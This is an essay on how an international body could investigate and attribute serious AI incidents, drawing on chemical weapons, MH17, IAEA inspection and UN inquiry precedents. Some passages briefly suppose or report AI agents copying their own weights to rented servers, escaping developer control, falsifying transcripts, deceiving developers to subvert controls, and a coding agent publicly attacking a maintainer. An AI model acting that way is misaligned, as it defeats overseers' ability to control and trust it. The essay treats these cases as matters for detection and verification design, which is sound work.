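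The supporters' reply is in the decision's preamble, which cites Article VIII of the Convention. Under that article, the conference reviews compliance and may take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope, while the secretariat carries out verification. The preamble also cites a paragraph of the Convention's Verification Annex on reports of alleged chemical attacks, under which inspectors are to include any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The drafters worded the IIT's task to match that paragraph, directing the secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

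The supporters seem to have had the slightly stronger case. Its weak point is that a duty to report clues about a weapon's origin falls short of a duty to name the culprit. But the IIT does not coerce anyone, and it leaves findings of non-compliance to the member states, so it is hard to see what authority it takes from the Security Council. Amending the Convention was not a realistic alternative, because an ordinary amendment fails if a single state votes against it. Syria could therefore have blocked an inquiry into its own conduct.

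The opponents next tried to block the funding. In October 2018 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included the new work, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all members. The full conference passed the budget in November by 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions, and rejected a proposal by Russia and China for a working group to review how the secretariat would carry out the June decision. The legal dispute has not ended. In October 2025 Russia's representative told the Executive Council that attribution still went beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

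Some states also feared that a contentious new team would jeopardize the agreement with Syria on which the Fact-Finding Mission depended, as Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* recounts. The mission nevertheless went on publishing reports. Syria's government refused to work with the IIT, which gained full access to the country only after new authorities replaced that government in December 2024. A disputed mandate can evidently still produce useful work. Any future AI treaty could avoid this quarrel by giving its inspectors the power to attribute responsibility from the start, before anyone knows whom they will accuse.

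### A coalition of the affected: MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, formed a Joint Investigation Team with Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine to conduct a criminal inquiry. A year later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to set up an international tribunal. The team continued its work because it needed nobody's permission to examine wreckage, intercepted calls and photographs that its members already held or could obtain.

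In 2018 the team announced that the missile launcher had come from a Russian army brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022 and acquitted a fourth. The team suspended its work in February 2023. It had found strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else.

Those findings came from countries with a stake in the answer, as Russia, which denies involvement, has said ever since. Ukraine belonged to the team even though Russia accused it of the shooting. Malaysia was also a member, and in 2019 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said the case against Russia had been political from the start.

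In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took the matter to a body with a much wider membership, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which is the UN agency for air travel. Its founding treaty lets its council decide disputes between members. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had breached international air law, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between governments. Russia, which had walked out of the proceedings in 2024, appealed to the International Court of Justice.

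The sequence could work for AI. A group of states whose networks had failed could pool their logs within days and later present them to a body that more countries trusted. But nearly 11 years passed between the crash and the ICAO decision. The coalition also had physical wreckage, whereas the decisive records of an AI incident might all be in the suspect state's data centres. And if the coalition consisted of one great power's allies and the suspect was the other great power, many governments would probably treat the coalition's report as one more accusation.

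### What would start an AI investigation

Someone also has to decide when to begin an investigation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed proposal, a set of eight criteria that sort AI incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that other countries can ignore. Three kinds of event automatically fall into the first category, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. The argument for escalating these events automatically is that there may be little time to act and that nobody can see both the cause and the damage.

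The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model qualified for international coordination. An unidentified coding agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work merited only an alert. They excluded a case in which an army used AI for targeting, because the framework adopts any military exemptions in existing rules. The mandate of the UN's scientific panel has the same gap, which would be a serious defect in a trigger for attribution.

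A second difficulty is that "loss of developer control" is a good reason to escalate if the developer admits it, but in a disputed case it is what the investigators would be trying to establish. Gomez and colleagues recognise that developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. A shorter account of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), adds that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, so intelligence agencies and journalists had to find them.

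Legal duties to report could fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

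Under California's SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues found only one clause in the law that applies without confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. Nobody has reported an injury from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, so the loss-of-control clause would not have required OpenAI to report it, though the deception clause might have.

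Neither law gives foreign governments or UN bodies a right to see the reports, and neither applies to a laboratory run by another state. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records a broader complaint from experts who met in London in December 2025, that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". Faster documentation would still help an attribution body, because a report that a developer filed within 72 hours, before any foreign government had complained, would be good evidence of what the developer's staff knew and when.

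The United States and China, which have most of the world's computing power, may also tell each other about incidents directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Few details are public, and the governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident. Such a channel could prevent a panicked response in the first hours, but a government could also use it to send a false denial, and other countries would have no part in it. At most it could help to start an investigation, for example if the two governments agreed in advance that either could refer an unresolved message to outside experts.

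A better trigger would depend only on what victims can observe. The OPCW's arrangement for Syria is a reasonable model, because the IIT could begin work once the Fact-Finding Mission had found that a chemical attack was likely, without any evidence of who did it. For AI, a state could report damage or intrusion on its own networks, and a small technical group could check that state's logs to see whether an AI agent was probably responsible. If so, the full inquiry would open. In the invented case of the payment networks, all three foreign victims could have met this test in the first few days, whatever the laboratory's government was saying.

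Rivals might abuse such a trigger to get investigators into each other's laboratories. Requiring a political body to approve each case would prevent this, but it would again let states block investigations. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any other, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. No state has ever requested one, which suggests that a well-designed trigger is not enough if governments fear retaliation for using it.

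### Members, conflicts of interest and money

The Security Council asked for staff from "as wide of a geographical basis as is practicable" when it set up the JIM. From April 2017 a Guatemalan diplomat, Edmond Mulet, led the JIM with deputies from Switzerland and Malaysia, so none of the three came from a permanent member of the Council. The IIT drew its staff for the Kafr Zeita investigation from all five OPCW regional groups. It also sought assessments from outside specialists of different nationalities, none of whom had worked on the incident before. Russia still rejected the findings of both bodies. Geographic balance probably does more to persuade undecided governments than to persuade the accused one.

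Balance will be harder to achieve in AI. The people who understand the most capable models mostly work for a few companies, hold shares in them, or hope to work for them. Academics and nonprofit evaluators are more independent but often need those companies' permission to study their systems. Barring everyone with a connection would leave a panel without the expertise to check what the engineers of the system under investigation told it. Barring all Americans and Chinese from the panel in a dispute between their countries would have much the same effect.

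A sensible compromise would separate expertise from judgement. The leaders, who decide what the evidence shows, would come from countries outside the dispute and have no financial tie to any AI developer. Specialists with ties could still run tests and answer written questions if they disclosed their shares, research funding and job offers, and if the inquiry published their answers where security allowed. Nobody should work on a case involving a current employer or its direct competitor. On the most contested tests, specialists from the two rival countries could work together and check each other's work. This would be slow, but either government would find it hard to dismiss a result that both groups of specialists accepted.

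A lack of money can stop an inquiry, just as a veto can. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council agreed to create a commission of inquiry into atrocities in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. By June the UN's human rights chief was warning that the commission could not deliver results "until and unless funding is made available", according to The Star's *Funding crisis stalls UN probe into possible war crimes in Congo* (2025). Established bodies are also short of money. The IIIM (2026) reported that its regular budget had not risen since 2020 despite a growing workload, and that donations did not make up the difference. The UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, the IIMM (2025), had to cut a fifth of the staff posts funded by its 2026 regular budget, while donors' cutbacks threatened its evidence analysis and witness protection.

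An AI investigator would have unusual costs because it would compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world and need its own computers to run and test models. It would also need strong security from the first day. In April 2018, while the OPCW was dealing with attacks in Syria and Salisbury, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military agents near its headquarters preparing to hack its networks. A body that held a copy of a leading model's weights would be a far more tempting target than the OPCW.

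AI companies could easily afford all this, but their donations would create the dependence that the staffing rules are meant to prevent. Compulsory contributions from member states are better in principle, though a large contributor can pay late or not at all. The best protection would be a reserve, paid in before any case arises and large enough to fund one full investigation through to its report. A government that disliked the direction of an inquiry could not then stop it partway by withholding money.

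### Which host would suit an AI mandate

The Security Council has the strongest powers but is the least likely to agree. Its unanimous vote in 2015 is somewhat encouraging, since Russia supported creating an investigator that might blame its ally. But Russia could end that investigator's work by vetoing its renewal, and an AI inquiry might have to accuse a permanent member directly. The Council is therefore more useful as a backup that could order a smaller state to cooperate with an existing body.

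A treaty organisation like the OPCW would be the strongest host in the long run, because its members would have accepted its powers in advance. Governments have no comparable treaty for AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, provides for a conference of its parties, but it excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. To do what the OPCW's conference did in 2018, this conference would have to stretch its treaty much further.

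The General Assembly is therefore probably the best host for a small permanent body. No single state could veto its creation, nearly every country would have a vote, and the Assembly could include military systems in the mandate if enough members wished. The body would need consent to enter a laboratory, so at first it would depend heavily on evidence from victims and from network operators in other countries. If a serious incident happened before the Assembly had acted, the Human Rights Council could be a quicker substitute, provided that people had been hurt and someone would fund the investigation. A coalition would be the fallback if both failed.

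The Assembly could also give the job to its existing scientific panel on AI. This would save time, and the panel already has members from every region and rules on conflicts of interest. But governments share information with the panel voluntarily, and some would stop if the panel might accuse them of lying. A separate investigator could use the panel's scientific work and contacts without involving the panel in any accusation.

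## Getting access: the record of nuclear inspectors

Whichever organisation hosted an AI investigator, its staff would eventually have to ask a government for access. No inspectorate has more experience of this than the IAEA. Its legal rights are far stronger than those an AI investigator could expect for years, but governments have still kept its inspectors out of the places that mattered most.

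### The IAEA's rights of access

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member without recognised nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points in each plant that the government and the agency have agreed in advance. They usually give at least a day's notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. The government can reject any inspector the agency proposes. Between visits, seals and cameras maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is.

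Routine inspections do little to detect a plant that a state has not declared. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and in response the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, from uranium mines to the manufacture of sensitive equipment. It also grants "complementary access", which lets inspectors look for undeclared material or clear up inconsistencies. In most cases they must give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons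 Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. North Korea and Syria have never brought the protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

If the IAEA considers a government's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may include undeclared locations. It must consult the government first. If the two disagree, the Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the government to provide it. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wrote that the agency was far too reluctant to use special inspections and had attempted only two by then, in North Korea and Romania. The Romanian inspection took place in 1992, when the post-communist authorities wanted the agency to examine plutonium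 experiments from Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule. The agency reported results within about four months.

If inspectors cannot get access, the IAEA's Board can refer the state to the Security Council for non-compliance without proof that anyone diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board can instead report that the agency is unable to verify that nobody did. An AI treaty would do well to copy this rule, so that a government could not end an inquiry by refusing access. Even after a referral, though, the IAEA cannot force entry, and the outcome depends on the Council.

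### North Korea refuses, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. The next month, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the government declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from making it. The isotopes in the two should have matched if both came from the same operation, but they did not, and the analyses pointed to several operations. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" and told the Security Council that another pair should exist somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

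Inspectors decided to look for the waste, since it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores. At one, agency officials had seen what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now hid. At the other, workers had covered the site with earth and planted trees and shrubs.

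The agency first asked for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept, and formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea answered that both sites were military and non-nuclear. The Board backed the request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its obligations and referred the case to the Security Council. Six weeks later the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to meet them.

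North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, but inspectors did not get their samples. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, their other way of working out how much plutonium it had made. A deal with the United States that October froze the plants but postponed access to the suspected waste stores for at least five years. In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. The agency had never been able to verify North Korea's original declaration, according to its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

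Inspectors found the discrepancy within months because North Korea had made a specific claim and handed over material they could check it against. An AI investigator would want governments to make equally specific claims before a crisis. Enforcement failed, however, because North Korea was willing to leave the treaty rather than open two sites. Governments would presumably insist on a right to leave an AI treaty too.

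### The Syrian reactor, 2007–2026

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Over the next seven weeks Syria removed equipment from the ruins, then demolished and buried what was left. The following year American officials said the building had been a secret nuclear reactor. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA expressed regret that nobody had given it the information in time and that the bombing came before the agency could establish the facts.

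Syria let inspectors visit in June 2008. They took samples that contained particles of processed natural uranium, as well as graphite and stainless steel. Syria said that the building had served a missile programme and that the uranium came from the missiles that destroyed it. The agency thought the missiles were an improbable source, given the shape and distribution of the particles. It asked to return to the site, see the debris and visit three other locations with suspected links to the site. Syria refused, arguing that these places were military and non-nuclear and that it owed no further information about them. The agency replied that safeguards agreements contain no exception for military sites, and repeatedly offered to arrange visits that would protect Syria's secrets.

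For the next three years the agency relied on the evidence available to it. Two member states supplied pictures taken soon after the bombing, which showed a large central hall, shielding and what appeared to be a pool for spent fuel. The pumps on the site could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria claimed that they supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but the pumps were not connected to that plant until Syria rearranged the pipes after the bombing. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It declined to assess the three other locations because it knew too little about them.

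The agency never requested a special inspection, although Heinonen had urged it to the previous November. On 9 June 2011 the Board nevertheless found Syria in non-compliance, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

Little changed for 13 years. In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, the agency got permission to take new samples (SpaceWar, 2025). It sampled the three related locations and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025). Assad fell that December, and by June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had agreed to unrestricted access.

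Syria's new government prompted the biggest discovery. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about an undeclared site, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said that inspectors who went there in August had to "tear down walls" to reach the hidden uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. At the bombed site, excavation had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency called "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

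In its report of 1 September 2026, the agency said it could now "establish" that Assad's government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a plant that made fuel for the reactor and a store for that fuel. The pipes alone would have added only a little to the case made in 2011. The fuel, and the design information that the new government handed over, probably did more to settle it.

On 9 September the Board closed the matter by consensus and declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Some of the history is still unknown. Grossi said he had no current instructions to investigate North Korea's alleged help further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Britain, which supported closing the file, told the Board that it still wanted to know where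 the material had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

So the agency had been right in 2011, with little more than one site visit, other states' pictures and a careful comparison of Syria's story with the physical evidence. That is encouraging for an AI investigator who gets inside only once, but it is a single case, and confirmation took another 15 years and a change of government. Romania's cooperation in 1992 also followed a change of government, and new rulers have an obvious reason to expose their predecessors. Heinonen mentions South Korea and Libya as states that cooperated without such a change. But investigators dealing with a live AI emergency could not wait for a government to fall or change its mind. They would have to publish their best judgement based on partial access, as the agency did, and be equally frank about the places they could not assess.

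### Iran since June 2025

Unlike in Syria, inspectors in Iran have lost track of material they had already measured. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90% enriched. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have been unable to verify this stockpile since the attacks.

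By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into nearly every undamaged facility at least once, but into none of the bombed ones, according to the Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). In the latest quarter, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

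In its latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, the agency said it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite pictures have been a poor substitute for visits. The agency could see activity at two other enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, but could not tell what it was for.

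Continuity of knowledge saves inspectors from starting over. If a seal is intact, they can rely on the last measurement of what is behind it. Once the record has a gap, they have to find and measure everything again, and a shortfall could mean that someone took the material or that bombing buried it. Iran might now be unable to prove its account of the material, even if that account were true to the kilogram.

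Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidentiality (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's statement that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Iran may well be using the threats as an excuse, but its concern is not absurd, because an accurate inventory of what survived would help anyone planning another attack.

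The attacks also left the outside world with less information. If a state bombed a foreign data centre because it suspected a loss of control, it might destroy the records that could have shown whether the suspicion was correct. The bombing would also give the owner a reason to keep inspectors out of every other data centre.

### What AI would need before a crisis

The most useful preparation would be a declaration of large data centres and of the advanced AI models that run in them. It could give each site's location, owner, power supply and chips, and name the people responsible for each model. Inspectors could then look for discrepancies, as they did in North Korea. For nuclear plants, the IAEA calculates "material unaccounted for" by subtracting what inspectors measure from what the books record. An AI inspectorate could attempt something similar with computation. Suppose a data centre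 declares 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the declared work adds up to only 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about a third of the computation is unexplained. But the 40% of capacity is an estimate, and if the chips ran at 26%, nothing is missing. The method might reveal the secret training of a large model, but it would be almost useless for finding a few agents running on a handful of servers, which an investigator of a loss of control might need to do.

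An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. India and Pakistan face the same problem with their nuclear installations. They have agreed not to attack them, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Governments could attach a similar promise to declarations about AI, though Iran would have reason to doubt that it would hold in a war.

Inspectors would need some way to recognise a declared model. One option is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file containing the model's weights. Changing even one number in the file produces a completely different string. A developer could deposit the hash with an outside body without revealing the weights. After an incident, inspectors could compute the hash again to check that the laboratory was showing them the same model. A match would not prove that this model had caused the incident,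 or that no other copy existed. Inspectors also could not tell from a mismatch how similar the two models were.

Researchers have made some progress on the harder problem of linking a model to its output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's recorded output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same starting conditions. The method tolerates the small numerical differences that arise when the same model runs twice, and it could detect a heavily compressed version of a model within about 300 tokens (fragments of text). An investigator could use it to test whether a declared model wrote a disputed transcript, but would need a trusted copy of the model and records of how it was run.

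The logs need protection from later editing. A laboratory could add to each log entry a hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry would break the chain from that point on. If the laboratory also sent the latest hash to an outside body every hour, it could not later rebuild the chain without detection. In the invented case of the payment networks, this would have helped explain the eleven-hour gap in the laboratory's access log. If valid hashes had continued to arrive on that Sunday, someone must have deleted entries later. If they had stopped, the recording had failed or someone had switched it off, and the outside body would have known within about an hour.

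Such a chain shows only that nobody changed an entry after its hash left the building, not that the entry was true. Preventing falsified transcripts like those of July 2026 would require keeping the recording equipment where agents could not reach it.

Governments would also have to agree on terms of entry. Two hours' notice may be short enough for a uranium plant, because uranium particles are difficult to clean away, but an official can delete a log in seconds. The duty to preserve records should therefore apply at all times. Governments could approve a roster of inspectors in advance to avoid disputes over nationalities and visas during an emergency. They should also agree beforehand whether a state could delay inspectors by calling a site military or citing a threat of attack, since North Korea, Syria and Iran have all used one or the other of these arguments.

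Much of the equipment for stricter verification does not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that overlapping methods could eventually give states confidence, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against anyone determined to cheat. Governments could start now with declarations, deposited hashes and a roster of inspectors, which would be less ambitious.

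### Weights are not uranium

Uranium is hard to make and cannot be copied, and it leaves particles, which inspectors found at the Syrian site nine months after the bombing. An AI model's weights have none of these properties. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a complete copy abroad in about 13 minutes. The copy need not leave any physical trace, and the original would still be in place.

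A gap in the inspection record is worse for AI than for nuclear material because model weights can be copied. If inspectors one day find and measure all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium, they will have answered the most urgent question about it. But if inspectors returned to an AI laboratory after a month's absence and found the declared weights on the declared server, neither that inspection nor any later one could rule out that someone had copied them. Chips are better suited to long-term monitoring because nobody can copy them over a network and a model needs some kind of hardware to run.

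Uranium also stays where people put it. When a government's nuclear declaration is wrong, someone has lied, made a mistake or failed to notice a theft. An AI agent might have copied its own weights to rented servers without officials knowing, so their declaration could be honest but false. Inspectors would be wrong to treat every discrepancy as evidence of bad faith, and a government that had really lost control might welcome their help in finding the other copies.

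Inspectors can copy a digital log exactly, unlike a uranium sample, and give it to laboratories in several countries. Each laboratory can check the hash to confirm that it has the same file. This works only if somebody kept the log, so preserving records before a crisis matters even more for AI than it did for the IAEA.

### Managed access

Even an innocent government would hesitate to let foreigners search an AI laboratory, which might hold valuable trade secrets or military plans. Managed access lets inspectors check a particular claim without seeing unrelated secrets. The Additional Protocol allows a state to request it, provided that inspectors can still do their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more practical detail. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random, or limit chemical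 tests to showing whether particular substances are present. It may also log off its computers, which would hide most of the evidence in an AI case.

The IAEA used an unusual form of managed access in 2015 at Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Iranian staff collected the samples themselves by wiping surfaces while the agency monitored them. Critics objected to letting a suspect collect the evidence, but the agency maintained that its procedures ensured the samples were authentic. Its analysts found two particles that appeared to be processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion.

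For AI, the easiest check would be to compare the hash of a model's weights with the one on deposit. Inspectors would learn only whether the two matched. A claim that no official had ordered agents to attack a foreign network would be harder to check, because the evidence might be anywhere in millions of log entries. One possibility is to copy the whole log to a computer with no network connection, in a room that both sides guard. Inspectors would bring a search program, which the laboratory's engineers could read before it ran. The program would release only the matching entries, and a few inspectors from uninvolved countries would read them.

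Both sides would have ways to detect cheating. Inspectors could add test entries to the copy and check that the search found them, and use the deposited hashes to check whether the laboratory had removed anything. A search would still miss an order that an official had given aloud or in coded language. It would also miss anything the inspectors had not thought to look for, which is a serious weakness in an investigation that starts with several rival explanations. Inspectors would therefore need a right to request a wider search, and someone other than the suspect government would have to decide whether the first results justified it.

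The IAEA offered to protect military secrets at the disputed sites in both North Korea and Syria, and both governments still refused access. Managed access can help when a government's secrets are unrelated to the accusation, but it does little when the government is hiding what inspectors want to find. Refusing even a yes-or-no check should therefore count against a government, though only modestly, because it might fear an attack or distrust the inspectors. Refusal should count more if the government had agreed to the terms before being accused, because it would be breaking a promise.

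## Investigating from outside when a state refuses entry

UN commissions of inquiry have repeatedly investigated governments that refused them entry. The commissions on North Korea and Syria reached detailed findings mainly by interviewing people who had left. Investigators shut out of an AI laboratory could use many of the same methods. But they would also have to find out whether anyone had told the AI system to act as it did, which is harder to establish from abroad than the existence of a prison camp.

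### Commissions that worked from abroad

In March 2013, the Human Rights Council created a three-member commission on North Korea, led by Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge. North Korea answered that it "totally and categorically rejects" the commission. China, where most people who flee North Korea go first, declined to let the commissioners visit the border region. They therefore looked for witnesses elsewhere. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014), more than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the commission held more than 240 confidential interviews.

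To report an individual incident, the commission generally required a credible first-hand source, independently corroborated by at least one other credible source. It judged a witness's credibility separately from the accuracy of the information, because an honest person can still be wrong. In a few cases that did not meet the two-source requirement but seemed worth including, it identified its sources, according to the detailed findings that the UN Human Rights Council released with the report.

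The political prison camps are the best example of the method. North Korea denied that they existed. Former guards, prisoners and neighbours described them, and commercial satellite images confirmed four camps, which the commission estimated held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. The images showed that the camps were still operating, but only people who had been there could tell the commission about the starvation and executions inside. The commission also obtained videos and photographs taken secretly, and used those it could authenticate. It asked for sharper satellite images, which it believed some states had, but received none.

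The commission could not confirm many of the most recent abuses that campaigners and journalists had alleged, because no more than 30,000 potential witnesses had left the country, most of them from provinces near China, and they usually needed a long time to reach safety and find the courage to talk. It also could not confirm reports that officials tested chemical and biological weapons on disabled people on an island. One former official recalled two occasions when the authorities sent prisoners to a hospital whose doctors spoke of medical experiments, but nobody gave the commission a first-hand account of the experiments. The commission estimated that well over 200,000 people brought from other countries might be victims of enforced disappearance, and said that a more precise figure would require information from North Korea.

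Fear was a bigger obstacle than distance. Most potential witnesses would not speak even in confidence, because they thought North Korea was still watching them and would punish their relatives. The commission turned down offers to telephone people inside the country. In principle, it let witnesses testify in public only if they had no close family left there or their relatives did not seem to be at risk, and it refused some volunteers on these grounds. Some witnesses used false names, and a few wore hats and sunglasses. In its reports, the commission often left out the time and place of an event to protect the person who described it.

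This last precaution would work badly in an AI investigation. If six engineers were on duty the night an AI system escaped, their government could work out from almost any useful detail which of them had talked. Investigators might have to get a witness and the witness's family out of the country before publishing anything, or use the testimony only to decide which records to look for.

The Syrian commission had many more people to talk to. The Syrian government kept its investigators out for more than 13 years, so they conducted interviews in neighbouring countries and from Geneva, and analysed photographs, videos, satellite images and medical records. The UN Human Rights Council reported that they had completed 3,840 interviews by July 2015 and, in a later report (2021), 7,874 by January 2021. In 2013 the commission's members said they did not lack information despite being kept out, according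 to UN News' *Syria Commission of Inquiry briefs Security Council* (2013). That was a fair claim, since millions of Syrians were leaving the country and many had filmed what they saw.

Even so, the commission often found it easier to establish what had happened than who had done it. After the massacre of more than 100 people at Houla in May 2012, it could not at first rule out any of three possible perpetrators, according to Wikipedia's article *Independent International Commission of Inquiry on the Syrian Arab Republic*. After further investigation, it blamed government forces and an allied militia that August. In June 2013 it found reasonable grounds to believe that four attacks had involved toxic chemicals, but it could not identify the chemicals, the means of delivery or the perpetrators.

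Later evidence has supported the North Korean findings. In 2021 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, reported that consistent information still gave reasonable grounds to believe that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity. But OHCHR also had to work from outside, so its report added more evidence of the same kind, not the confirmation an inspection could have provided.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

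Governments also keep investigators away from accidents, and one Cold War case is closer to an AI emergency than a prison camp is. In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. American agencies suspected that the victims had inhaled spores accidentally released from a military microbiology facility in the city. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. An accidental release would have been embarrassing, and it would also have raised the question of whether the facility was violating the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

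In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin. They said 64 of the patients had died, all of them intestinal cases. Several of the Western scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought their account was plausible but needed more evidence.

The infected meat explanation was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. The timing probably made it more convincing. People had fallen ill over nearly six weeks, but the usual estimate was that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to cause symptoms. A single release did not obviously explain the later cases, whereas meat that people kept eating would have.

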